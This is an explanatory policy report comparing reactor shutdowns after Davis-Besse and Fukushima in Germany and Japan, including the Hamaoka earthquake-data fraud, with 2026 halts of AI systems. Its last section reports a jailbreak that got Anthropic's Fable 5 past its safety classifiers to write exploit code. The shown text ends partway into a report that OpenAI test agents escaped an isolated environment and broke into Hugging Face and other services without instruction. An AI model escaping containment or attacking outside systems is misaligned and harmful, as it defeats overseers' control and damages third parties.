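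Counting only the weeks of a delay also makes almost any risk look small. At a core damage rate of 1 in 100,000 a year, running the reactor for 47 more days would add a chance of core damage of only about 1 in 780,000. At 10 times that rate, the added chance would still be only about 1 in 78,000. The owner could repeat the argument for each further delay, and the NRC would never reach a date when waiting a little longer looked dangerous. A limit on the yearly rate avoids this problem because the rate does not depend on the length of the delay.

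The GAO also explained why the NRC had missed the corrosion earlier. NRC inspectors knew of signs of leaks and rust at the plant but did not recognise their importance or fully pass the information on. The NRC regarded FirstEnergy as a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. Its opinion of the company had also influenced how it read the evidence at Peach Bottom, where Philadelphia Electric's poor reputation made the tip easy to believe.

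The GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance for shutdown decisions and develop a way to spot early signs of declining safety at a plant. The NRC disagreed with both recommendations, but says it made other changes, including more training for inspectors and a better system for learning from events at other plants.

Davis-Besse stayed shut until March 2004, two years after the discovery. FirstEnergy replaced the damaged head with an unused one from the abandoned Midland plant in Michigan. The NRC also examined the company's safety culture before allowing the restart.

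## Reactors shut by political decision after Fukushima: Germany and Japan

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake off north-eastern Japan sent a tsunami over the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The flood cut power to the reactors' cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. Within a week, German ministries were ordering the country's oldest reactors to stop. By May 2012, no reactor in Japan was running.

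After Fukushima, the German and Japanese governments stopped reactors in which nobody had found a new defect, whereas the NRC had hesitated to stop a reactor at Davis-Besse that probably had cracks. The observable failure that set off the German and Japanese halts had happened at another company's plant and, for Germany, on another continent.

### Germany's three-month moratorium

German policy on nuclear power had already changed direction twice. In 2000 the government and the utilities agreed to phase it out, and parliament amended the Atomic Energy Act accordingly in 2002, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's country profile *GERMANY 2011* (2011). In December 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's coalition extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years, according to Gleiss Lutz, a law firm that acted for the utility E.ON. The tsunami struck three months later, when Germany's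 17 reactors supplied about a quarter of its electricity.

On 14 March Merkel suspended the extension for three months. The next day she announced that every reactor that began operating in 1980 or earlier would shut for the same period while experts reviewed the whole fleet. Seven reactors were that old. An eighth, Krümmel, was newer but had been out of service since 2009 and stayed off. Hans-Jürgen Papier, a former president of the Constitutional Court, objected that a government cannot suspend a law that parliament has passed.

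Merkel could not close a reactor herself, because the German states supervise reactors on the federal government's behalf. The federal environment ministry therefore asked the states to issue orders under section 19(3) of the Atomic Energy Act. This provision lets a supervisor stop a reactor temporarily, or order an end to a condition that breaks the Act or the licence or that may endanger life, health or property through radiation. The ministry argued that Fukushima had raised a suspicion of danger, since the accident might show that designers everywhere had underestimated natural disasters, and that this suspicion justified a stop until someone had checked. It did not claim that any reactor was breaking the rules.

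A suspicion can be a sensible reason to stop a machine briefly, as when the FAA grounded the MD-11 in 2025 before it knew why an engine had come off. But the grounded MD-11s shared a design with the aircraft that crashed, whereas the German reactors resembled Fukushima's mainly in being nuclear and, in some cases, old. No one had yet compared the German reactors on either side of the 1980 cutoff. *Court backs German utilities' compensation claim* (2016), from the industry publication World Nuclear News, complains that the government acted without independent regulatory advice on the plants' safety.

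The German government was under clear political pressure. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) reports that about 250,000 people joined anti-nuclear protests in the days and weeks after the accident. Baden-Württemberg, a state with four reactors, was to vote on 27 March. According to leaked minutes of a meeting with industry leaders, the economics minister, Rainer Brüderle, attributed the decision partly to the coming elections. He said the minutes were wrong. In Baden-Württemberg, the Greens won enough seats to lead the next state government.

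The owners split over whether to sue. RWE shut Biblis A, in the state of Hesse, and then sued. Biblis B was already off for maintenance. E.ON declined to sue, which pleased the environment minister, Norbert Röttgen. "It is society and, in the end, parliament that decides", he said, as Breitenbach and Mara reported for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle. EnBW, which was 45 percent owned by the state of Baden-Württemberg, did not sue either.

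RWE's lawsuit automatically suspended the order because Hesse had not declared it immediately enforceable. The company could have restarted Biblis A in April but left it off, apparently because of the politics of restarting a reactor a few weeks after Fukushima. Under an NRC order with immediate effect, the owner could not have chosen to restart.

Higher profits from coal also offset part of the owners' losses. Jarvis and colleagues estimate that the closures cut operating profits from nuclear plants by about $1.6 billion a year but raised profits at coal plants by about $0.7 billion. The four nuclear companies owned many of those coal plants.

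### The engineers' review and the ethics commission

The Reactor Safety Commission, a group of experts that advises the environment ministry, reported in mid-May. It had assessed on paper how well each plant could withstand events worse than those it was designed for. It found that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and loss of power. Their robustness varied from one hazard to another, and older plants were not consistently weaker than newer ones.

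The commission did find one serious gap among the oldest reactors. Four of them, Biblis A and B, Brunsbüttel and Philippsburg 1, had no demonstrated protection against the crash of even a small military jet. That was a good reason to demand improvements or to close those four, but German officials had known about the gap for years, and it was unrelated to the tsunami. The review had also taken only weeks and relied heavily on the owners' documents, so its reassuring findings about flooding also deserved some caution.

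Merkel had meanwhile consulted a second body, the Ethics Commission for a Safe Energy Supply. Its 17 members included bishops, a sociologist who studied risk and the head of the chemical company BASF. Its chairmen were Klaus Töpfer, a former environment minister, and Matthias Kleiner, president of Germany's main research funding body. Some members held that a nuclear disaster could have no limits in space or time and so could not be weighed against ordinary costs, while others were willing to weigh nuclear power against the alternatives. Both groups agreed that Germany should give up nuclear power because it could replace its reactors with less dangerous sources, and the commission recommended closing them all within a decade.

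The commission accepted that Fukushima had not changed the physical risk of German reactors, but thought the accident had changed people's understanding of that risk because it happened in a rich and technically advanced country. This meant that no engineering result could have brought the eight reactors back. The moratorium had a review and an end date, but it never set conditions for restarting the reactors.

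The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, voted for the phase-out on 30 June 2011 by a large majority that included the opposition Social Democrats and Greens. The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act, dated 31 July, ended the eight reactors' right to produce power and set closing dates for the other nine, the last at the end of 2022. The government later let the final three run until April 2023 because Russia had cut gas supplies.

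### An unlawful order and a lawful statute

RWE won its case in February 2013, when Hesse's higher administrative court held that the state ministry had acted illegally, according to World Nuclear News' *Court rules Biblis closure unlawful*. The ministry had made a procedural error by not giving RWE enough time to respond before the closure, Industrial Info Resources reported. The court also found that the ministry had no legal grounds for the order. In January 2014 it emerged that the Federal Administrative Court had dismissed Hesse's appeals, according to Power Magazine's *Forced Closure of Nuclear Plant Is Unlawful, German Supreme Court Rules*.

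RWE said it had lost more than €1 billion in 2011 from the closure of Biblis, according to World Nuclear News' *German nuclear shutdown unlawful*. Most of that loss cannot be attributed to the moratorium, which lasted only three months, and RWE sued for €235 million. E.ON and EnBW also claimed damages for the moratorium, but courts in Hanover and Bonn rejected their claims in 2016. The judges held that the two companies had lost their right to compensation by cooperating with the government instead of challenging the orders when they received them.

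The statute fared much better in court than the orders. E.ON, RWE and the Swedish state-owned company Vattenfall complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the phase-out had expropriated them. The court rejected that claim on 6 December 2016 (Wehrmann, 2016, *Germany's constitutional court backs speedy nuclear exit*). Expropriation in German law means that the state takes property to use it for a public purpose, whereas the phase-out only limited what the owners could do with their plants. Its *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (Federal Constitutional Court, 2016) found the law "for the most part compatible" with the constitution.

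The judges also held that parliament could treat Fukushima as a reason to speed up the phase-out even without new findings of danger in Germany. They saw the amount of nuclear risk a society accepts as a political judgement. A ministry using section 19(3) had to show that the legal conditions for stopping Biblis were met, but parliament only had to pursue a legitimate aim and treat the owners fairly.

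It had fallen short on the second point in two ways. The 2002 law had guaranteed the owners fixed amounts of electricity, and RWE and Vattenfall could no longer produce all of theirs before the new closing dates. Owners had also spent money on their plants between the extension of December 2010 and the moratorium, relying on a law that parliament then reversed. The state had to compensate them for both, but it owed nothing for the loss of the 12 extra years. Vattenfall welcomed the ruling as confirmation that the immediate shutdown without compensation had been unlawful, though this described only the part of the judgment it had won.

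The court gave parliament until June 2018 to correct this. Parliament passed a law that year, but it never took effect because the European Commission had not approved it in the form the law required. Vattenfall complained again, and in 2020 the court found that parliament had still not met its duty to do so (Federal Constitutional Court, *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act*, 2020).

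Vattenfall could also use international arbitration, which the German companies could not. In 2012 it brought a case against Germany in Washington under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy, and claimed €4.7 billion. The tribunal never ruled on the merits. In March 2021 the government agreed to pay the four companies about €2.43 billion, and they agreed to drop their cases. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON's nuclear subsidiary €42.5 million.

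Germany took ten years to settle compensation with the power companies for a decision it had made in four days. Parliament could have avoided much of the delay by including compensation in the 2011 law. The delay did not affect the closures, because none of the companies' cases would have reopened a reactor.

### The request to Hamaoka

On 6 May 2011 Japan's prime minister, Naoto Kan, asked Chubu Electric to stop every reactor at Hamaoka, the company's only nuclear plant, about 200 kilometres south-west of Tokyo. He used no legal power, and acknowledged that he was making a request and could not order the company to comply. He said he would try to persuade it if it refused.

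Chubu's directors agreed to the request on 9 May. Units 4 and 5 stopped within the week, and Unit 3, which was already off for inspection, did not restart. Two older units had closed permanently in 2009. Later accounts often describe the request as an order, including The Independent's *Japan’s ‘most dangerous’ nuclear power plant admits to manipulating earthquake safety data*. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) correctly calls it a request. Because it was a request, Chubu had no legal claim to compensation, but refusing would have been risky because the company depended on the government for its electricity prices.

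Kan singled out Hamaoka because of its location, where government seismologists put the chance of a powerful earthquake within 30 years at 87 percent. If the risk is the same every year, that is about 7 percent a year, or 13 percent over the two years Chubu was expected to need to build a sea wall. For the five American reactors shut in 1979, the annual chance of an earthquake beyond the plants' design was 1 in 1,000 or less.

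The two figures measure slightly different things. Hamaoka's builders had planned for a magnitude 8.5 earthquake and an 8-metre tsunami, so the forecast earthquake might well have done no serious harm. But the tsunami at Fukushima had reached 15 metres, and that plant's owner had also believed it could cope with any likely wave. Kan had a specific hazard at Hamaoka and a reason to doubt the defences against it, which is more than Merkel had for most of the German reactors. The earthquake has not happened in the 15 years since, but this is weak evidence that he was wrong, because at a risk of 7 percent a year the chance of 15 years without one was better than one in three.

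He had told Chubu that it could restart the reactors once it had better defences, such as a sea wall. The company built a wall 22 metres high, but the reactors stayed off because Japan had by then replaced his condition with a much more demanding one.

### How the other reactors stopped

The rest of Japan's reactors shut down without an order. Japanese law required each reactor to stop for an inspection roughly every 13 months, and by custom the utility then asked the prefectural governor and the host town's mayor for consent before restarting it. Governors and mayors had no legal veto, but after Fukushima few were willing to agree, and few utilities were willing to restart a reactor without their consent.

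In June 2011 Japan's industry minister, Banri Kaieda, declared that reactors which had passed their inspections were safe to restart. But in July Prime Minister Naoto Kan's government also required "stress tests", computer studies of how a plant would withstand events beyond its design. This gave local leaders who had been close to agreeing to restarts a reason to wait.

Japan's reactors shut down one at a time as their inspections came due, and none restarted before the last, Tomari 3, shut down on 5 May 2012. That left Japan without nuclear power for the first time in 42 years, according to *Japan’s Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026), a chronology by the website Nippon.com. The country's 54 reactors had supplied about 30 percent of its electricity before the accident.

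Like the owner of Millstone in 1996, the Japanese utilities had shut down their own reactors and then found that they could not restart them. The government therefore did not have to prove anything about any reactor. Reactors stopped in the order their inspections fell due, regardless of risk, so a dangerous reactor that had just passed its inspection could run for another year even if safe ones had to stop sooner.

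The exception was Ōi, on the coast north of Kyoto. In June 2012 Kan's successor, Yoshihiko Noda, judged that the region faced serious power shortages and decided to restart two reactors at the plant. They ran from July until their next inspections, in September 2013. Japan then had no reactors running for almost two years.

### The new regulator and the courts

Japan's old nuclear regulator was part of the industry ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. In September 2012 Japan replaced that regulator with a separate Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). The NRA's rules of July 2013 required backup power, equipment to limit the damage if a core melted, and stronger protection against earthquakes, tsunamis and terrorist attacks.

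The rules applied to existing reactors as well as new ones, and owners had to satisfy the NRA before restarting. The US licensing pause after Three Mile Island had held back only new reactors. Japan's owners had to re-examine the geological faults under their sites and recalculate the worst earthquake and tsunami each plant might face. The NRA then assessed the calculations and the equipment built to match them. Sendai 1, in the far south-west, was the first reactor to pass and restarted in August 2015.

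A judge could stop even a reactor that had passed its safety review. In March 2016 a district court in Otsu issued an injunction against Takahama 3 and 4 at the request of residents of the neighbouring prefecture. Unit 3 was running, and its owner shut it down the next day. It was the first time a Japanese court had stopped an operating reactor. The judge thought the owner had not adequately explained why the plant was safe. A higher court disagreed and lifted the injunction a year later.

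In December 2017 the Hiroshima High Court barred Ikata 3 from running because of the danger from Mount Aso, a volcano 130 kilometres away. The court lifted the injunction in 2018, issued another in 2020 and lifted that one in 2021. Each time, the judges considered much the same evidence that the NRA had accepted. Some asked whether the NRA's conclusion was reasonable, while others decided for themselves whether the owner had proved its case. An owner could not predict which approach a court would take.

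By January 2026, 15 of the 33 reactors that could still operate had restarted, though not all of them run at once. The NRA counted 11 in operation that September, according to *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

The fifteenth was Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, owned by TEPCO, which also owns Fukushima Daiichi. It passed the NRA's technical review in 2017, but from 2021 until the end of 2023 the NRA barred TEPCO from operating the plant because of security failures. The governor of Niigata prefecture gave his approval only in November 2025. According to The Japan News' *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Reactor Restarts after Delay* (2026), the plant now has a sea wall 15 metres above sea level, several backup power sources and devices to prevent hydrogen explosions.

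The reactor restarted on 21 January 2026, but an alarm sounded while operators were withdrawing the control rods, and they had to stop it until 9 February. A second alarm interrupted power generation for ten days in March. A damaged part caused it rather than an electrical leak, according to The Straits Times' *Commercial operation begins at TEPCO’s recently rebooted nuclear plant in Japan*. Commercial operation began on 16 April. In November TEPCO postponed the restart of a second reactor at the site after finding a construction problem, according to Paraskova (2026) in *Japan’s Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart*.

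### False earthquake data at Hamaoka

Chubu applied to restart Hamaoka 4 in 2014 and Hamaoka 3 in 2015. The central question, which Kan had raised, was how hard an earthquake could shake the plant. In September 2023 the NRA broadly accepted the company's estimate, which relied on figures that had been manipulated.

To estimate the shaking, engineers simulate an earthquake many times with slightly different assumptions. Chubu told the NRA that it had produced sets of 20 simulated earthquakes and used the one closest to the average of each set. Xinhua reported that outside lawyers found Chubu's staff had first picked the result they wanted, then chosen the other 19 so that it would be closest to the average.

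An invented example shows why this works. Suppose honest simulations give peak shaking between 80 and 160 units, with an average of 120. An engineer who wants an answer of 100 picks a run that gives 100, then keeps running the program until he has 19 more results that average about 100. Every simulation in the set is genuine, and the chosen one is the closest to the set's average. A reviewer who sees only those 20 cannot tell that other runs were left out.

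The lawyers found false explanations, concealment or other improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that the falsification had begun by about 2012 and that managers dismissed warnings from staff in 2019 and 2021. The NRA learned of it only in February 2025, from a whistleblower. The Japan News' *Japan's Hamaoka Nuclear Plant May See New Screenings amid Data Fraud Scandal* (2026) reports that Chubu admitted the misconduct that December. The company made it public in January 2026, and in July the NRA announced that Chubu had tried to hide evidence after the investigation began.

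The return conditions had given Chubu a strong motive to cheat. Kim's *Japan regulator to pause Chubu Electric nuclear power plant review pending report* says the company expected the restart to save about 260 billion yen a year in power purchases. Senior managers had made an early restart a main business target and harshly reprimanded the team responsible for the slow review. The lawyers thought this pressure might have driven staff to cheat, though they did not directly link the president or the chairman to the manipulation. Both men resigned in September.

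Chubu withdrew its applications the same month and said it would apply again after reforming itself. It recorded losses of 370 billion yen on its nuclear business, according to dpa-AFX's *Chubu Electric Power Turns To H1 Loss, But Revenue Rises* (2026). In November the industry ministry ordered it to improve its operations, and the company submitted a plan to rebuild the organisation, according to Jiji Press's *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026).

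The affair weakens the claim that slowness is the only problem with Japan's reviews. The NRA examined Hamaoka for nine years before accepting the ground motion figures, and it still missed the manipulation. As at Millstone and Peach Bottom, an insider had to report the problem. The reactors were off throughout, so nobody was relying on the false data to stay safe. The affair also does not prove that Hamaoka was unsafe in 2011, since the figures at issue came later.

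### The deaths and costs of replacement power

When a reactor stops, other power stations burn more fuel, unless people use less electricity. In the most detailed study of the German case, Jarvis and colleagues compared what happened from 2011 to 2017 with an estimate of what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly records of demand, weather, prices and power-station output to predict how much each plant would produce with and without the closures. They then estimated the pollution from the extra fossil fuel and the deaths it would cause.

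By their estimates, the closures removed about 53 billion kilowatt-hours of nuclear power a year. Hard coal replaced more than half of it, and imports and gas most of the rest. Wholesale electricity prices rose by 3.9 percent. Air pollution killed more than 1,100 additional people a year, and the total cost to society was about $12 billion a year. The published version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis et al., 2022), revised that total to between €3 billion and €8 billion.

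Other estimates differ widely:

| Source | Additional deaths | Additional CO₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Jarvis and colleagues, from reported emissions | About 1,100 a year | 36 million tonnes a year |
| Jarvis and colleagues, from air monitors | About 540 a year | Not estimated this way |
| *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* | 5,800 in total | 230 million tonnes in total |
| WePlanet | 24,000 in total | 950 million tonnes by March 2026 |

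The figure of 540 is the study's second estimate of the damage, $4.3 billion, divided by its $7.9 million value for a life. That estimate covers only people living within 20 kilometres of a power station, so it probably misses many deaths. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* is a preprint that also used hourly data. WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026) comes from a group that campaigns for nuclear power, and its carbon figure is four times the preprint's. That figure is best treated as an upper extreme.

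Defenders of the phase-out point out that German coal plants did not burn more coal than before. Jarvis and colleagues agree that coal output stayed roughly constant between 2010 and 2017, but argue that it would otherwise have fallen because wind and solar power were growing fast. A better objection is that renewables grew so fast partly because the reactors were closing. Germany raised its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 30 to 35 percent after the decision. Jarvis and colleagues tested a case in which the phase-out had added 30 billion kilowatt-hours of renewable power by 2017, which they considered an upper bound, but in their main estimates they assume it added none.

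The study's estimate also depends on its baseline, in which the reactors keep running. Under the 2002 law, several of the oldest would have used up their allowances within a few years anyway. Measured against that law, the 2011 decision caused fewer deaths than the study estimates, and the 2010 extension would have prevented the rest. Putting the same value on every death also raises the estimated cost, because air pollution mostly shortens the lives of old and sick people.

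These objections could reduce the estimate considerably, but it would still not be small. Against this cost, the closures reduced the risk of a nuclear accident. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that Fukushima will cost $330 billion to $750 billion over forty years. For the closures to have paid for themselves at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, the eight to ten closed reactors, had they stayed open, would have had to produce an accident of that size about once in every 330 to 2,000 years of operation per reactor. By 2011, the world's reactors had run for some 14,500 years and had two such accidents, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, or about one every 7,000 years of operation. An accident in a densely populated part of Germany could cost more than Fukushima, but it would have to cost several times more to change the result, even at the end of the range most favourable to the closures.

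In Japan, Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that the loss of nuclear power raised electricity prices, which led people to use less electricity and caused more deaths in very cold weather, as Jarvis and colleagues summarise. Prices rose much more in regions that had depended heavily on nuclear power, so the researchers could compare cities with different price increases. They estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities with 28 percent of Japan's population. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the total would be about 4,500. They noted that even the lower figure exceeded the deaths attributed to the evacuation around Fukushima.

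That comparison is less informative than it looks, because the evacuation deaths had already happened and the shutdown could only prevent deaths in some future accident, which nobody can count. Electricity prices also rose because imported gas was expensive in those years and the yen fell sharply from late 2012. Some people used less electricity because the government had asked them to or because the disaster had changed their habits, and these effects are hard to separate from the effect of price. Still, the basic finding is plausible, since heating protects old people in winter and the poorest households are the first to turn it down.

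### How the decision-makers defended themselves

Merkel, a physicist by training, told the Bundestag in June 2011 that Fukushima had changed her mind. She had accepted the remaining risk of nuclear power because she was convinced that, by any human judgement, the worst would not happen, but now it had happened in a country as technically capable as Germany. Her argument was about the reliability of experts' estimates, so it applied to Germany even though the country's riverside reactors were not exposed to tsunamis.

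Merkel's reasoning has some merit. If engineers estimate one severe accident per 100,000 years of reactor operation and the record suggests one per 7,000, it is sensible to trust the next such estimate less. But this lesson applies more to some plants than to others. TEPCO had set aside warnings of a larger tsunami, and a weak regulator had let it. Germany's Reactor Safety Commission had just reported that German plants were better protected against the same failures. Merkel's reasoning supported a close review of every reactor and perhaps the closure of the weakest. It did not show that the coal plants that would replace the closed reactors were safer, and the evidence on air pollution indicates that they were not.

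In Japan, the main argument for the shutdown was that the public had lost trust in those responsible for nuclear safety. Utilities and officials had said for decades that a meltdown could not happen, so after 2011 they could not credibly vouch for the remaining reactors. On this view, the reactors had to stay off until someone else could vouch for them. That justified creating the NRA and making every old reactor pass its review. It less clearly justified keeping reactors off during the two years before the NRA had any rules to apply, when restarting the best-protected plants under a temporary standard would have saved fuel and probably lives. Noda tried something like that at Ōi, and large crowds protested outside his office.

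Röttgen defended the phase-out as parliament's decision to make. He argued that experts can estimate how likely an accident is but have no special authority over how much risk a country should live with. Germany's Constitutional Court agreed. In the United States, by contrast, the Supreme Court held after Three Mile Island that the NRC did not even have to study the fear that a restart would cause. In a 2015 survey that Jarvis and colleagues cite, more than 81 percent of German residents still favoured the phase-out.

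The same paper expresses doubt that people had the facts they needed, because deaths from air pollution attract much less attention than a nuclear accident. The Bundestag had the authority to ask for an estimate of those deaths before it voted, and could still have closed the reactors. It also had the authority to close the coal plants first, but it set closing dates for the reactors in 2011 and none for coal until 2020.

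## AI systems halted in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone the same day, and the public did not get Fable 5 back until 1 July. Later that summer OpenAI and Anthropic halted parts of their training and testing after AI agents they were testing broke into other organisations' computers.

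No American agency licenses AI models the way the NRC licenses reactors. An executive order of 2 June had called for a framework under which developers could show the government new models up to 30 days before release, but S&P Global (2026) describes the framework as voluntary. Officials who wanted to stop a model already on sale had no certificate to suspend, so they used export law.

### Why a ban on foreigners stopped everyone

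On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic says the model can find and exploit software weaknesses better than all but the most skilled human experts. The company gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for defending computer systems. It sold Fable 5 to the public with *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking.

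Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and it faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

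Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Checking individual logins would not have been enough, because many companies had built the models into their own software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned clients that a foreign employee could use Fable 5 this way without ever opening an Anthropic account. Americans therefore lost access to models that the government had not forbidden them to use. Customers could still use Anthropic's other models.

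### What the government knew

Lutnick's letter did not explain the government's concern, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a *jailbreak* of Fable 5, a way of prompting the model that gets round its safeguards. The officials had given the company only "verbal evidence" of it, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company found a report that it believed was the source, and said the report showed the model identifying a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

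On 30 June Anthropic gave a fuller account. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw, which Anthropic had not mentioned in its first statement. Anthropic had since tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also found that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If that is right, foreigners barred from using Fable 5 could still get everything in the report from other models.

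Anthropic chose those tests and had an interest in the result. But according to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic reported their view accurately, the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had apparently led to the halt.

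There was still a case for a short stop. Fable 5 had been public for three days, and officials could not be sure how much more the technique would unlock in a model that was a formidable hacking tool without its safeguards. The FAA was similarly unsure when it grounded the MD-11 in 2025. But comparing the reported results with what other models could do took little time, and Anthropic says it had done this by the evening of the order. An 18-day stop is therefore hard to justify on what is publicly known.

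The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, prompted the letter by raising concerns with the White House, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau for export controls, would neither confirm nor deny this at a House hearing in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said. "It was based on our evaluation of the risks." When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that CAISI handled assessments.

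Officials were right to take a warning from Amazon seriously. Its researchers had actual results, and the company sells Anthropic's models through its cloud business, so a halt would cost it sales. But Amazon also develops competing models, which is a good reason to publish the evidence in such a case.

### An export law with an awkward fit

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler said they did not have to approve such a letter. The government could therefore act quickly and without publishing any findings.

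The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Yet Lutnick's ban applied to foreigners from every country, including close allies.

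It was also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. Someone abroad who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but not the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department did not already have that power.

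Commerce's best reply would be that a foreign company can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers, as Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Export rules already exempt a program's machine-readable form from this kind of control inside the United States, even though an engineer can laboriously work out the source code from it.

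Because the order relied on export law, it also did not match the danger. A jailbreak is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign spy, but the ban applied only to foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, Americans could have kept using Fable 5 with the weakness unfixed. The jailbreak defeated Fable 5's safeguards, so it was not an obvious reason to withdraw Mythos 5 from organisations that Anthropic had deliberately trusted with fewer safeguards.

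Anthropic complied with the directive and negotiated, but a customer, Legion LegalTech, which used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have it struck down. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

### Allies and critics

Foreign governments had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, and the ban cut them off without warning. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a nation depending on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". Just Security found it ironic that the US government had made Anthropic disable a system its allies relied on, a week after a presidential memorandum insisted that no company should be able to disable an AI system on which American national security staff relied.

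Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "baffling" because the administration was also loosening controls on advanced chip sales to China. Yann LeCun, former head of AI research at Meta, blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying his "ridiculous fear mongering" had invited the intervention. Two days before the letter, Amodei had called for mandatory testing of powerful models by qualified third parties. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

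Some of the suspicion came from an older dispute over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had labelled it a supply-chain risk. A federal judge struck down one of the two designations in August, partly because it violated Anthropic's right to free speech, but an appeals court upheld the other in September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). This history makes it reasonable to ask whether the June order was about safety alone, but it does not show that the order was punishment, and the fairly quick settlement is some evidence that it was not.

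The Congressional Research Service also recorded reports that other countries had renewed their efforts to rely less on American technology. Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) reports that more companies in the United States began discussing open models, which they can download and run on computers they control. The most capable of these models came from China, so the order, which was meant to keep American technology from adversaries, may have made Chinese technology more attractive.

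### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. He wrote that suitable safeguards were in place and that talks had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The version with fewer safeguards returned before the one with more. This makes sense if the government cared mainly about who used the model, since it could approve a short list of organisations but not the whole public.

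Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026), a criterion that no one could check.

The first letter had required only that Anthropic apply for a licence "until further notice", so the terms of return were settled in the talks. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by the company's figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so closing a gap that Anthropic considered minor made the service somewhat worse for every customer.

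Anthropic also made broader promises that did not involve repairing Fable 5. It would give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. These promises resembled the commitments to long-term improvements that the owners of Babcock & Wilcox reactors made in 1979 in order to restart.

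Anthropic began drafting a way to score jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, based on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the technique in Amazon's report would score very low on the first measure. If officials and companies had agreed on such a scale in advance, Lutnick would have had to explain why a low score justified a halt.

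The episode also gave companies more reason to comply with voluntary measures. On the day Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos 5, another developer said it was releasing its new models only to a small group of partners at first, at the government's request. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the June executive order.

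### OpenAI's pauses after the July attack

On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI agents had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had also got into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). No human had told them to attack any of these companies.

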